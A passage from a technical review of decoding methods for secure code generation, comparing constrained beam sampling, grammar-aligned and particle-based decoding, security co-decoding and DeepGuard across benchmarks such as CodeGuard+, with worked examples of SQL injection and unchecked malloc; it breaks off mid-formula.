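Suppose a model writes 25 programs for a prompt, 15 pass the tests, and 9 of those 15 are also secure. With $k = 1$, the formulas reduce to simple shares, so secure-pass@1 is 9/25, or 36%, and secure@1pass is 9/15, or 60%. With $k = 5$, secure-pass@5 is 92%, because five programs picked from the 25 will usually include at least one of the nine that are secure and pass the tests.

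If no program passes the tests for a prompt, secure@1pass counts that prompt as 0, which changes how we should read the results.

To decide whether a program was secure, Fu and colleagues used two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar.

### Constrained Beam Sampling

Fu and colleagues compared three decoding methods: nucleus sampling; beam sampling, which randomly draws the prefixes to keep; and Constrained Beam Sampling, which adds rules about which phrases the program must and must not contain. They wrote these rules by hand for each prompt, and they say an undergraduate security course teaches enough to do so.

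For the page that returns an image, the program must contain `send_from_directory` and must not contain `send_file` or `os.path.join`. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Extend the kept prefixes by sampling the next token, avoiding any token that might lead to a forbidden phrase.
2. Also extend them with tokens from the required phrase, even if the model finds those tokens unlikely.
3. Sort the results into groups according to how much of the required phrase they contain, and keep the most probable prefixes in each group, $B$ in total.

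The groups keep prefixes in the search that an ordinary search would drop. Suppose $B$ is 2 and sampling has produced two prefixes with probabilities 0.30 and 0.20, neither of which has begun the required phrase. A third prefix, which the method forced to begin the phrase, has probability 0.02. Ranking by probability alone would keep the first two. Constrained Beam Sampling keeps the best prefix from each group, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.02, so the safe function stays in the search. Beam search dropped the safe opening in Tree 1 because it does not group prefixes this way.

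The method uses less randomness than plain beam sampling. It draws new tokens at random, but then keeps the most probable prefixes in each group, as beam search would.

The unsubscribe page has no required phrases. Its forbidden phrases are a variable after a plus sign or a percent sign, a variable inside a call to `format`, and a quoted `%s`. These match the usual ways of pasting the address into the database command, but not a Python f-string, which places the variable in braces inside the text. A program could therefore satisfy all the rules and still be open to SQL injection.

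The method doesn't always produce a program that satisfies the rules, so Fu and colleagues kept running it until they had ten programs that did, or had generated 100 in total.

### Results

On the full benchmark, CodeGen's secure-pass@1 was 26.07% with nucleus sampling, 33.77% with beam sampling and 51.25% with Constrained Beam Sampling. The rules therefore accounted for 17.5 of the 25.2 points gained, and the change from nucleus to beam sampling accounted for the other 7.7.

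Beam sampling scored higher than nucleus sampling for six of the seven open models and about the same for the seventh. Adding the rules raised secure-pass@1 for all six ordinary models.

Prefix tuning made much less difference than earlier research had suggested. It raised CodeGen's score on the old security rate from 53.65% to 71.91%, but its secure-pass@1 only from 26.07% to 29.14%, because SVEN, the prefix-tuned model, wrote fewer working programs. Switching plain CodeGen from nucleus sampling to beam sampling raised secure-pass@1 by more than twice as much, without any training.

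The first version of the paper tested CodeGen, SVEN and StarCoder2 on only 23 prompts, covering nine types of weakness, and used CodeQL as the sole checker. The last column of the table below is secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1, which gives the share of correct programs that were also secure. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | secure@1pass | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
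| CodeGen, nucleus | 66.66 | 43.17 | 59.50 | 65 |
| CodeGen, beam sampling | 86.17 | 63.74 | 66.89 | 74 |
| CodeGen, constrained | 76.00 | 76.00 | 79.13 | 100 |
| SVEN, nucleus | 55.60 | 47.48 | 80.01 | 85 |
| SVEN, beam sampling | 71.63 | 62.19 | 69.44 | 87 |
| SVEN, constrained | 82.17 | 82.17 | 83.48 | 100 |
| StarCoder2, nucleus | 81.50 | 52.49 | 66.55 | 64 |
| StarCoder2, beam sampling | 85.83 | 65.69 | 66.80 | 77 |
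| StarCoder2, constrained | 66.17 | 65.30 | 66.96 | 99 |

With the rules in place, almost every correct program was secure. But the rules did not help StarCoder2 overall. For five of the 23 prompts, the constrained method found no program that satisfied the rules, and Fu and colleagues scored those prompts as 0. After they removed these five and one other difficult prompt, the constrained method scored 88.35%, against 82.94% for beam sampling. This subset favours the constrained method because it leaves out the prompts on which that method failed.

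The smaller experiment also shows that a defence can raise the security score by producing code that doesn't work. On the unsubscribe page with nucleus sampling, SVEN's secure-pass@1 was 72.8 points lower than plain CodeGen's. SVEN often left the database command unfinished. In one example, the whole command was the word SELECT and a question mark. For a page that greets visitors by name, SVEN scored 100% on the old security rate, against 35.2% for CodeGen, but only 4% of its programs were both correct and secure, against 26.4% of CodeGen's.

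### Are the correct programs more secure?

Beam sampling could raise secure-pass@1 by producing more programs that work or by making the working programs secure more often. The secure@1pass score seems designed to separate these effects. On the full benchmark, it was lower with beam sampling than with nucleus sampling for all seven open models, which suggests that beam sampling makes working programs less likely to be secure. For CodeGen, the score was 37.26% with beam sampling and 40.86% with nucleus sampling.

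However, secure@1pass depends on more than security, because prompts with no correct program count as 0. In the smaller experiment, every correct program that CodeGen wrote under the rules was secure, since pass@1 and secure-pass@1 were both 76.00%. Its secure@1pass was still 79.13%, which measures only the share of prompts for which CodeGen wrote at least one correct program.

The simpler calculation in the table's last column, the share of correct programs that were secure, gives a different result. On the full benchmark, this share was 55.0% for CodeGen with beam sampling and 52.3% with nucleus sampling. It was higher with beam sampling for four of the seven models and lower for the other three. In the smaller experiment, it was higher with beam sampling for all three models.

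One likely reason for the disagreement is that beam sampling produces similar programs. Fu and colleagues ran the smaller experiment ten times, generating 25 programs per prompt each time. Their confidence intervals for secure-pass@1 were about twice as wide with beam sampling as with nucleus sampling. The intervals should have been similar if the programs had been equally independent under both methods. When all the programs for a prompt take the same approach, they often succeed or fail together, so more prompts have no correct program, and each of these prompts lowers secure@1pass.

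The simple share is also flawed, because it gives more weight to prompts with many correct programs. If beam sampling mainly adds correct programs on prompts where secure code is easy to write, the share rises even though the code for each prompt is no more secure. A better comparison would use only the prompts for which both methods produce several correct programs.

For CodeGen on the full benchmark, beam sampling improved secure-pass@1 mostly by producing more correct programs. The share of correct programs rose from about 50% to about 61%. If 52.3% of those had been secure, as with nucleus sampling, secure-pass@1 would have been about 32%, close to the actual 33.77%. In the smaller experiment, StarCoder2 produced only slightly more correct programs with beam sampling, and most of its 13-point gain came from a larger share of them being secure. So the evidence doesn't show that beam sampling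 generally makes correct code more or less secure.

### The missing comparison with deterministic search

These results don't show that sampling is more secure than deterministic decoding. Both nucleus sampling and beam sampling are random, so randomness cannot explain the difference between them. Neither version of the paper includes deterministic beam search in its results tables. The claim that sampling is more secure rests on a remark by Fu and colleagues that ordinary beam search often generates incorrect or vulnerable code, in which case its single output is useless.

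If anything, the results suggest the opposite, because the random method that did better is the one more like beam search. Its gain could come from comparing many prefixes rather than from the randomness, in which case deterministic beam search of the same width might do as well. It might also do worse, for the reasons that Tree 1 and Tree 2 illustrate, and only a direct test could settle the question.

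Fu and colleagues argue that sampling gives a model more opportunities to explore, but they report results for $k = 1$, which measures a single output. In the example above, 36% of the programs were both correct and secure, but a set of five drawn from them included at least one such program 92% of the time. A deterministic method, whose output never changes, has the same score at every $k$. An experiment could therefore find no advantage for sampling at $k = 1$ and a large one at $k = 5$.

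The settings make the two random methods harder to compare. Fu and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a temperature of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.95, to match the earlier work on SVEN. A temperature that low makes a safe program less likely on some prompts, such as Tree 2, and more likely on others. They ran beam sampling with a width of 25, far wider than the usual two to five. A different temperature or a narrower beam could change the size of the gap between the two methods, and perhaps which one does better.

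### What else could explain the gain from the rules

The improvement from Constrained Beam Sampling is large, but the method had advantages that the unconstrained methods lacked. For example, it could discard programs that broke the rules, up to a total of 100 per prompt, and try again, while nucleus sampling and beam sampling had to keep every program they generated.

Ordinary sampling could use the same filter. If 40% of its programs satisfied the rules, it would need 25 draws on average to collect ten that did. At 10%, the limit of 100 draws would still yield ten on average. The results tables don't include this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from guiding the search rather than discarding the failures. Guidance should matter more where the model almost never writes the required phrase by itself, because almost no samples would pass the filter.

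Fu and colleagues knew which flaw each prompt was meant to provoke, and wrote the rules to prevent it. A developer with a new program has to guess which flaws are likely before writing any rules. In the first version of the paper, some rules also helped with the task itself. The rules for the unsubscribe page required the program to use the right variable and the right database, which would help it pass the unit test whether or not it was secure.

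Fu and colleagues report that every open model given the expert security rules scored higher than GPT-4 with nucleus sampling, including CodeGen, which has only 2.7 billion parameters. But GPT-4 received no security rules. Its instructions were to write error-free code that compiled, without importing extra libraries, and they didn't mention security. The result shows that expert rules can make up for a weaker model on these prompts, but not that the small models would write more secure code than GPT-4 if both had the same guidance.

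Static analysis may also overstate the security of code that follows the rules. The rules for the unsubscribe page forbid the usual ways of pasting text into a database command, and analysers check for similar patterns. A model that can't use those patterns may produce an unusual flaw instead, and if the analyser misses it, the program counts as secure. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis can be wrong and that their unit tests don't cover every situation.

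### Generating the whole program at once

Fu and colleagues also tried a method that works on the whole program at once instead of writing it from left to right. This method can apply its rules to the finished text. A half-finished program is hard to judge because a missing check on the visitor's input may still appear a few lines later.

They adapted MuCoLa, a method that other researchers had developed for ordinary prose. It represents each token of a draft as a vector, called an embedding, and adjusts all the vectors together to lower a quantity called the energy:

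$$\mathcal{E}(\tilde{e}) = -\log P(\tilde{e} \mid x) - \sum_i \lambda_i\left(\epsilon_i - f_i(\tilde{e})\right).$$

Here $\tilde{e}$ is the draft. The function $f_i$ is small when required phrase $i$ is present, $\epsilon_i$ is the threshold it must stay below, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of that requirement. The energy is low when the draft is probable and contains the phrases. For forbidden phrases, Fu and colleagues added similar terms with the opposite sign. Each round then updates the draft by

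$$\tilde{e}^{\,t} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(\tilde{e}^{\,t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{E}(\tilde{e}^{\,t-1}) + \delta^{t-1}\right).$$

The gradient term moves the draft towards lower energy in steps of size $\eta$. The random noise $\delta$ makes the procedure a form of sampling instead of a search for a single best draft. The projection replaces each vector with the vector of the nearest real token. If a requirement is still unmet, its weight increases. Fu and colleagues allowed up to 500 rounds.

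MuCoLa requires a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output tokens, so the experiment could test it on StarCoder2 but not on CodeGen. On the 23 prompts, 51.66% of its programs passed the unit tests, and 46.06% were both correct and secure, compared with 52.49% for nucleus sampling and 65.69% for beam sampling. About 89% of MuCoLa's correct programs were secure, so its main weakness was that its programs often failed the unit tests.

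Fu and colleagues give three reasons. A required phrase is often a single token in prose but is usually much longer in code. MuCoLa also confused punctuation marks, accepting a round bracket where the rule required a square one. Finally, the position of a phrase matters more in code. "The book is great" and "I like this book" both use "book" correctly, but a check for a null pointer is useful only if it comes before the program uses the pointer.

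Despite this result, later work such as *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) repeats the argument for judging whole programs. Livshits proposes enforcing security rules in diffusion models, which generate text by refining a complete draft instead of adding one token at a time. He argues that most security fixes affect only one or two lines, so a model could apply the rules to one function or loop at a time. He also argues that the rules must be hard limits on what the model can write, because a checker that finds no flaw may not have reached it.

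MuCoLa's failure is a reason for caution about this proposal, since access to the whole program was not enough to produce working code. But StarCoder2 was trained to generate code from left to right, and MuCoLa forced it to work differently. A diffusion model is trained to revise complete drafts, so it might handle the rules better.

### Later audits

Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, tested four defences, including SVEN and the constrained decoding method of Fu and colleagues, on new tasks. They used five open models, including the 7-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-Coder. The tasks came from BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT+, which each contain more than 1,000 tasks. Dai and colleagues made SecCodePLT+ by adding automatically generated unit tests to an existing set.

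Constrained decoding performed much worse here than in the original experiment. In eight of the ten combinations of model and collection tested, secure-pass@1 showed no statistically significant difference with and without it. The exceptions were Code Llama and Mistral on BigCodeBench. In both cases, the method increased the share of programs that worked, but Mistral's code was less secure with it, according to two of the three static analysers.

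The method also broke programs that had worked before. Dai and colleagues examined 31 such cases by hand, all from DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerable code | 21 |
| Did not follow the instruction | 4 |
| Wrote nonsense | 2 |
| Still contained a flaw that the analysers had missed | 1 |
| Other, such as a missing import | 3 |

In one example from the experiment, DeepSeek-Coder had to write code that would create several files, write a random digit in each and return the number of files. Its original program passed all the tests but used the folder name without checking it. Under constrained decoding, the model wrote a function that an analyser would not flag, but the function created no files and only returned the file count.

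Constrained decoding could also add a flaw. Without it, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a safe program that copied a spreadsheet and read the copy. When decoding was constrained, the model instead copied the file by pasting the file names into a system command, which would let an attacker run their own commands.

This audit does not exactly repeat the original experiment. Fu and colleagues wrote separate rules for each prompt, which would take a long time for more than 2,000 tasks. Dai and colleagues don't say which rules they used, and they describe the method as adding security advice to the prompt, such as an instruction to use a safe function. The poor results may therefore reflect rules that did not suit the tasks. That would still be a practical weakness, because a developer using the method on a large project would face the same problem.

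The audit also casts doubt on CodeQL's ratings. On the new tasks, CodeQL rated nearly all programs as secure, even those from models without any defence. Two other analysers, Bearer and Bandit, gave scores about 25 points lower for most models. For one defended version of Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeQL rated 99% of programs as secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. When Dai and colleagues inspected 44 programs by hand, they found that each analyser had missed flaws in 12 to 19 of them. Two large language models that they tried as judges instead reported many flaws that did not exist.

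This problem is probably less severe for CodeGuard+, because Fu and colleagues chose prompts for which an analyser could detect the flaws in the resulting code. In their smaller experiment, CodeQL rejected about 40% of the distinct programs that CodeGen generated with nucleus sampling, so it was finding many flaws. The true rate of secure code could still be lower than the reported rate for every decoding method.

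According to Dai and colleagues, SecurityEval takes its examples from the public website of the CWE catalogue, so models may have trained on them. SecurityEval supplied 60 of the 91 prompts in CodeGuard+, so a newer model's score on CodeGuard+ could partly reflect memorization. Dai and colleagues also consider CodeGuard+ too small for detailed analysis.

Newer models still write vulnerable code. Livshits cites a study by Yan and colleagues in which commercial and open models produced vulnerable code in 9.8% to 42.1% of cases, depending on the model. The study used Python tasks from collections that included SecurityEval.

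The audit by Dai and colleagues compares each defence with the same model undefended. It does not compare deterministic beam search with sampling. An experiment testing the original claim would have to use the same prompts, beam width and rules for both methods, and report results for several values of $k$.

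## Enforcing security rules on unfinished code

Fu and colleagues' rules name particular phrases, which a decoder can detect as soon as the model writes them. Many flaws are harder to detect early because they depend on code the model has not written yet. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in C where the prompt ends with a line that requests memory for a record, and the model must then set one field of the record to zero.

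```
person *p = (person *)malloc(sizeof(person));

/* vulnerable continuation */
p->status = 0;

/* safe continuation */
if (p == NULL) { return 1; }
p->status = 0;
```

If no memory is available, `malloc` returns a null pointer, and a program that uses this pointer crashes. Right after the `malloc` call, a checker cannot determine whether the program will be vulnerable, because the test for a null pointer may come next. Once the program has used the pointer without testing it, no later line can fix the mistake.

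A decoder that rejects code too early loses good programs. Suppose 70% of a model's programs test a pointer on the line after it appears. A decoder that rejects untested pointers as soon as they appear discards all of these programs. Waiting for the complete function keeps them, but the decoder may then generate 280 more tokens after a mistake at token 20. The best time to decide is at the pointer's first use, and finding that point requires a checker that can analyse incomplete code.

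Frequent checking is also slow. Huang and colleagues built an analyser that scores how secure a text appears. Generating 300 tokens took 6.9 seconds when they ran it once, 9.6 seconds when they ran it every 64 tokens, and 239 seconds when they ran it after every token.

### Forbidding a warning label

An early method tried to predict a flaw before the model wrote the vulnerable line. Storhaug, Li and Hu (2023), in *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding*, worked on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Most flaw detectors for these programs need complete functions, so they trained the model itself to give a warning:

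1. They trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on 186,397 contracts. This took a week on ten graphics processors.
2. They collected 1,117 flaws that several analysis tools had found in real contracts, and put a label naming the type of flaw at the start of each vulnerable line. They trained the model on 941 of these examples for about an hour, so that it learned to write the labels itself.
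3. During decoding, they set the probability of every label to zero.

They illustrate the last step with greedy decoding. At the start of a new line, the most probable token is the label for an integer overflow, and the overflow itself would follow. Since the label is forbidden, greedy decoding takes the next most probable token, which begins a different line.

Storhaug and colleagues tested the method on 176 contracts, each cut off just above a known flaw. Before the training with labels, 71% of the completions they could classify repeated the flaw. Afterwards, with the labels still allowed, 73% did, so this training alone did not make the code safer. The model correctly labelled 60 of the 129 vulnerable completions. Removing duplicate flaws from the same contract left 58 labelled and 35 unlabelled vulnerable completions. Forbidding the labels made 39 of the 58 labelled completions secure.

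The other 19 stayed vulnerable. The ban applies only to the label, so the model can still write the same line of code without a warning.

Storhaug and colleagues estimate that the method raises the share of secure code from 30% to 60%, but they combine a detection rate from the set without repeats with a vulnerability rate from the full set. A direct count gives a smaller gain, from 27% to 49%. Of the 176 completions, 47 were not vulnerable before the ban, and 39 more became secure with it. About half of the secure completions they examined were only whitespace. Another completion removed a flaw but also dropped a check on the account balance.

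The gain came from the security knowledge in the labelled examples and the rule against writing the labels. It did not depend on random exploration, because the implementation used greedy search.

### How blocking tokens creates a trap

A completion containing only whitespace satisfies a security rule without doing the task. Blocking tokens one step at a time can make such completions much more likely than under the original model.

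The usual procedure sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If $C(h)$ is the set of tokens allowed after prefix $h$, the new probability of an allowed token $v$ is

$$P_{\text{con}}(v \mid x,h) = \frac{P(v \mid x,h)}{\sum_{w \in C(h)} P(w \mid x,h)}.$$

The decoder allows a token if at least one acceptable program begins that way, however improbable that program is.

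In the unsubscribe example, the model gives 0.55 to a quotation mark, 0.40 to a question mark and 0.05 to a semicolon that breaks the command. Suppose the rules forbid broken commands and any pasting of variables into a command. Suppose also that after the quotation mark, the model pastes in the address with probability 0.99 and closes the quotation immediately with probability 0.01:

```
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ''")
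```

This command is safe from SQL injection, but it only deletes users whose address is blank. Every ending after the question mark is allowed.

At the first step, the decoder blocks the semicolon and rescales the probabilities of the other two tokens to 0.58 and 0.42. If it draws the quotation mark, it must block every ending that pastes in the address. The useless ending is the only one left, so its probability rises from 0.01 to 1.

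| Method | Blank-address command | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.55% | 40% |
| Blocking one token at a time | 58% | 42% |
| Drawing whole programs and discarding forbidden ones | 1.4% | 98.6% |

With the blocking rule, greedy decoding returns the useless command every time. Beam search of width 2 keeps both openings, so its result depends on which probabilities it uses to score them. The usual placeholder version scores higher with the original probabilities (0.36 to 0.0055), but the useless command scores higher with the rescaled ones (0.58 to 0.38).

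Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, derive the size of this distortion. If $Z(h)$ is the total probability of the tokens allowed after prefix $h$, then for two allowed completions $y$ and $y'$,

$$\frac{P_{\text{con}}(y)}{P_{\text{con}}(y')} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y')} \cdot \frac{\prod_{h'} Z(h')}{\prod_h Z(h)},$$

where $h$ runs over the prefixes of $y$ and $h'$ over those of $y'$. In the database example, the last factor is 100 in favour of the useless command.

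In one real case, a model had to compute the rank of a matrix with PyTorch 2.0. It assigned a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, a function that this version no longer has, and 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. When a decoder blocked the old name, the probability of `matrix_power`, which does a different calculation, rose from 0.20% to 57.70%, making it the most likely result. This happened because the decoder had already accepted the token `matrix` when it blocked the ending `_rank`.

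When much of the probability after a prefix falls on forbidden continuations, the decoder goes back, lowers the probability of the earlier choice and may replace it. In the PyTorch example, it keeps `matrix` only about 0.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real Python files that called older TensorFlow functions. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the right function name in 21.7% of cases without a rule, 35.6% with ordinary blocking and 49.3% with backtracking. Backtracking improved on ordinary blocking by applying the same rule better, without adding randomness or knowledge of security.

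The trap might explain some failures of security rules, such as the programs in Dai and colleagues' audit that lost both their vulnerable code and their function. Dai and colleagues did not examine token probabilities, so their audit cannot confirm this explanation.

### Learning from earlier samples

Sampling whole programs and discarding those that break the rule avoids the distortion. In the database example, it takes about 2.5 draws on average to get an allowed program. The method becomes impractical when the model rarely generates programs that satisfy the rule.

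Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, aim for the same distribution while generating one token at a time. They use grammars, which are formal rules about which texts are valid. For each prefix $h$, let $c(h)$ be the probability that the model, continuing normally, would finish with a valid text. The correct probability of the next token is then

$$Q(v \mid x,h) = \frac{P(v \mid x,h)\,c(hv)}{\sum_w P(w \mid x,h)\,c(hw)}.$$

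Ordinary blocking replaces $c$ with 1 whenever any valid ending exists. The true value of $c$ is 0.01 after the quotation mark and 1 after the question mark.

Computing $c$ exactly would require checking every possible ending, so their algorithm, ASAp, learns it from repeated samples:

1. Start by setting $c$ to 1 for every prefix that could still become valid.
2. Generate a text by using these estimates in the formula.
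3. Work backwards through the text, lowering the estimate for each prefix by the probability of the invalid endings found after it.
4. Repeat with the improved estimates.

In the database example, the first run still returns the useless command 58% of the time, so a developer who generates just one program gets no benefit. If the first run does return it, the algorithm learns that $c$ is 0.01 after the quotation mark, and the next run returns the same command only 1.4% of the time.

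Park and colleagues show the same problem by asking the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. The grammar accepts `00000` and any five-digit string that starts with 1. Without a grammar, Mixtral ended its string in 1 about 90% of the time. With ordinary blocking, the rate fell to 30%, because every run that began with 0 had to finish as `00000`.

They then tested Mistral-7B on 15 problems about manipulating text, 15 about short sequences of bits and six about parsing English sentences, taking 2,000 samples per problem. ASAp came closer to the correct distribution on both kinds of programming problem, but was slightly less close on parsing.

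The effect on correct programs was mixed. Compared with ordinary blocking, ASAp produced correct solutions 38% more often on the bit problems but 73% less often on the text problems. On one text problem, it returned 1,588 correct programs out of 2,000, while ordinary blocking returned 12. On another, it returned 69, while ordinary blocking returned 363. ASAp follows the model's probabilities more closely, so it helps only if the model assigns higher probability to correct programs. Some of its estimates were still inaccurate after 2,000 samples.

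*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must find each error before it can correct for it, which is slow when there are many different errors. This would matter for security rules, because a model can usually write the same flaw in many ways. ASAp needs random samples to find new errors, but it improves by learning which outputs break the rule, and it adds no knowledge of security.

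### Correcting the probabilities with weights

A particle method can make the correction within a single run because it compares several prefixes at once. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) extends each prefix with ordinary blocking, then multiplies the prefix's weight by $Z(h)$, the total probability the model gave to the next tokens that the rule allows.

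In the database example, a prefix that takes the quotation mark loses 99% of its weight at the next step. With ten prefixes, about six take the quotation mark and four take the question mark, but those four then have about 98.5% of the total weight. The method fails if all ten take the quotation mark, which happens in about 0.4% of runs.

Loula and colleagues also use checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. For Python, they remove any incomplete statement from the end of a prefix, run the rest on a test case and look for errors. This partly solves the problem of when to judge a prefix, because the checker only has to handle complete statements. Such a test would detect SQL injection in the unsubscribe page only if it supplied an attack string instead of an ordinary address.

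The experiments covered four tasks, with ten particles each. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except in the molecule task, where they measure how closely a molecule resembles a drug.

| Task | Check on unfinished output | Model alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python for data science | Run complete statements | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | Match columns to tables | 0.531 | 0.620 |
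| Formal planning goals | Simulate the plan | 0.063 | 0.419 |
| Drug-like molecules | Validate partial molecules | 0.132 | 0.577 |

The slow checks brought large gains on three tasks and a smaller gain on database queries. Correcting the weights added a modest amount, and resampling helped on every task except database queries. Most of the improvement therefore came from better information about the output. For Python, the check used the test case that came with the problem, which gave the full method information that the model alone did not have. None of the tasks measured security.

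*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares the trade-offs of these approaches. Particle methods run efficiently on graphics processors but use more memory. Methods that improve one sample after another, such as ASAp, can stop whenever the developer runs out of time.

### Steering with a security-trained model

Other methods don't need a written rule for each flaw. In co-decoding, a small model trained on secure code runs alongside the main model and suggests tokens. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing co-decoding method, CoSec+, and proposes a change to it.

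At each step, CoSec+ draws a token $v$ from the security model. If $S(v)$ and $B(v)$ are the probabilities that the security model and the main model give this token, it accepts the token when

$$\frac{B(v)}{S(v)} > 0.3.$$

Otherwise, it draws a token from the main model. The aim is to use the security model's token unless the main model gives it a very low probability.

But because a larger $S(v)$ makes the ratio smaller, the rule can reject a safe token when the security model gives it a higher probability. Suppose the main model gives a safe token a probability of 0.20 and a vulnerable one 0.80. If the security model gives the safe token 0.60, the ratio is 0.33 and CoSec+ accepts it. If the security model gives it 0.90, the ratio is 0.22 and CoSec+ rejects it. The safe token's final probability is 60% in the first case but only 18% in the second, slightly lower than the 20% it would have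 without a security model.

Hu and colleagues are mainly concerned with types of weakness that were absent from the security model's training data. They argue that the model's probabilities become more even in these cases, so its suggestions are close to random, and CoSec+ is more likely to accept them. The damage is greatest when the main model's probabilities are also fairly even.

CoGATE adds a gate that takes the next token from the main model when the security model's confidence is below a threshold. One version measures confidence by the highest probability that the security model gives to any token, and the other by the entropy of its distribution. A higher threshold blocks more of the security model's bad suggestions but also more of its good ones. In a test with StarCoder-7B, thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.7 worked best.

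Hu and colleagues tested six models on CWEval, a benchmark that uses five programming languages and tests both function and security. It covers weaknesses that the security models were not trained on. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten programs was both correct and secure.

| Model | No defence | CoSec+ | Gate by highest probability | Gate by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
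| CodeGen-2.7B | 27.5 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 33.1 |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 34.6 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| StarCoder-1B | 27.9 | 31.0 | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| StarCoder-7B | 29.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 30.2 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.0 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 56.8 |

Using the security model gained CoSec+ two or three points over no defence. The entropy gate added between 2 and 13 points by changing how that model is used. CoSec+, which has no gate, did worse when sampling was more random. For StarCoder-7B, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 lowered its score from 32.8% to 27.6%, while the score with the entropy gate stayed at about 35%.

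The gate did worse on an older set of prompts with familiar weaknesses, where StarCoder-1B's share of secure programs fell from 56.4% with CoSec+ to 37.7% with the gate. The gate also cannot detect when a security model is confident but wrong, and it does not change the rule that rejects the confident suggestion in the example above.

### One bias for the whole program

Huang and colleagues developed DeepGuard, which evaluates the prompt once and then makes the same adjustment at every step, so it never has to evaluate a prefix. They trained it on 803 pairs of programs, each with a vulnerable version and a secure one that does the same job.

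During training, each token gets a score $t_v$ that rises when the token appears in secure code and falls when it appears in vulnerable code. An analyser reads the model's internal states in its last four layers and gives the prompt a security score $s$ between 0 and 1. Before each draw, DeepGuard adds

$$b_v = (1-s)\,\frac{t_v}{\max_w |t_w|}$$

to the model's score for token $v$. Prompts that look riskier therefore get a stronger adjustment.

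The largest possible adjustment is 1 in either direction. In the unsubscribe example, at temperature 1, making the full adjustment for the question mark and against the quotation mark would raise the safe token's probability from 40% to 81%. But DeepGuard would also make quotation marks less likely in the rest of the program, where they may be harmless.

Huang and colleagues compared DeepGuard with CoSec, the predecessor of CoSec+, and with Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding. They used 18 prompts from CodeGuard+, covering weaknesses from DeepGuard's training data. The table gives secure-pass@1 in percent.

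| Model | No defence | CoSec | Constrained decoding | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6 | 63.1 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0 | 59.2 | 76.5 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8 | 62.2 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 80.7 |

DeepGuard scored best on three of the five models, and constrained decoding scored best on the two DeepSeek models. According to the paper's text, DeepGuard's correct programs were the most likely to be secure on all five models, but the paper's results show constrained decoding ahead on the two DeepSeek models. CoSec scored lower than using no defence on two models.

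For Seed-Coder-8B, almost all of the gain came from the token adjustment. Without it, the retrained model scored 61.5%, about the same as the original. Random token scores gave 61.1%, so the gain depends on what the method learned from the pairs of programs. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which allows little random exploration.

The adjustment made the models worse at ordinary programming. On HumanEval, the retrained Seed-Coder-8B's score fell from 79.6% to 72.1%, and the scores of the two other models tested fell by about five or six points. A developer can switch the adjustment off for tasks with no security risk, but must first recognise which tasks those are.

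## Guiding the search with a safety score

The defences in the previous section limit which tokens a model may write or adjust how likely each one is. A developer can also leave the model's probabilities alone, generate several candidates and choose among them with a separate reward model, like those that scored the mathematics solutions earlier. If the reward model scores safety, a search can rank candidates by that score instead of by likelihood.

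A search guided by an accurate safety score would correct both kinds of error by keeping the safe opening in both Tree 1 and Tree 2. It could also be fully deterministic.

Best-of-N applies the score to finished outputs, so it needs one score for each of its N candidates. Reward-guided beam search and tree search apply it to prefixes, so they can drop a bad prefix early and use the remaining computation on better ones, but they need many more scores. Best-of-32 calls the reward model 32 times, while a beam of eight prefixes with four candidate tokens each needs 32 calls at every step, or 1,024 calls for 32 tokens.

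A score for a prefix is also partly a forecast, as in the `malloc` example, whereas best-of-N judges the whole program.

### Beam search that samples

Researchers often use the name "beam search" for reward-guided methods that draw their continuations at random. One of these is Rebase, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inference Scaling Laws* to solve mathematics problems. It works as follows:

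1. Sample $N$ different first steps of a solution from the language model.
2. Score each of them with a reward model.
3. Divide the budget for the next step among the prefixes according to their scores.
4. Sample that many continuations of each prefix. Repeat steps 2 to 4, reducing the budget by one for every finished solution, until there are $N$ solutions.

If $R_j$ is the score of prefix $j$ and $B$ is the remaining budget, the number of continuations is

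$$W_j = \mathrm{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T_b}}\right),$$

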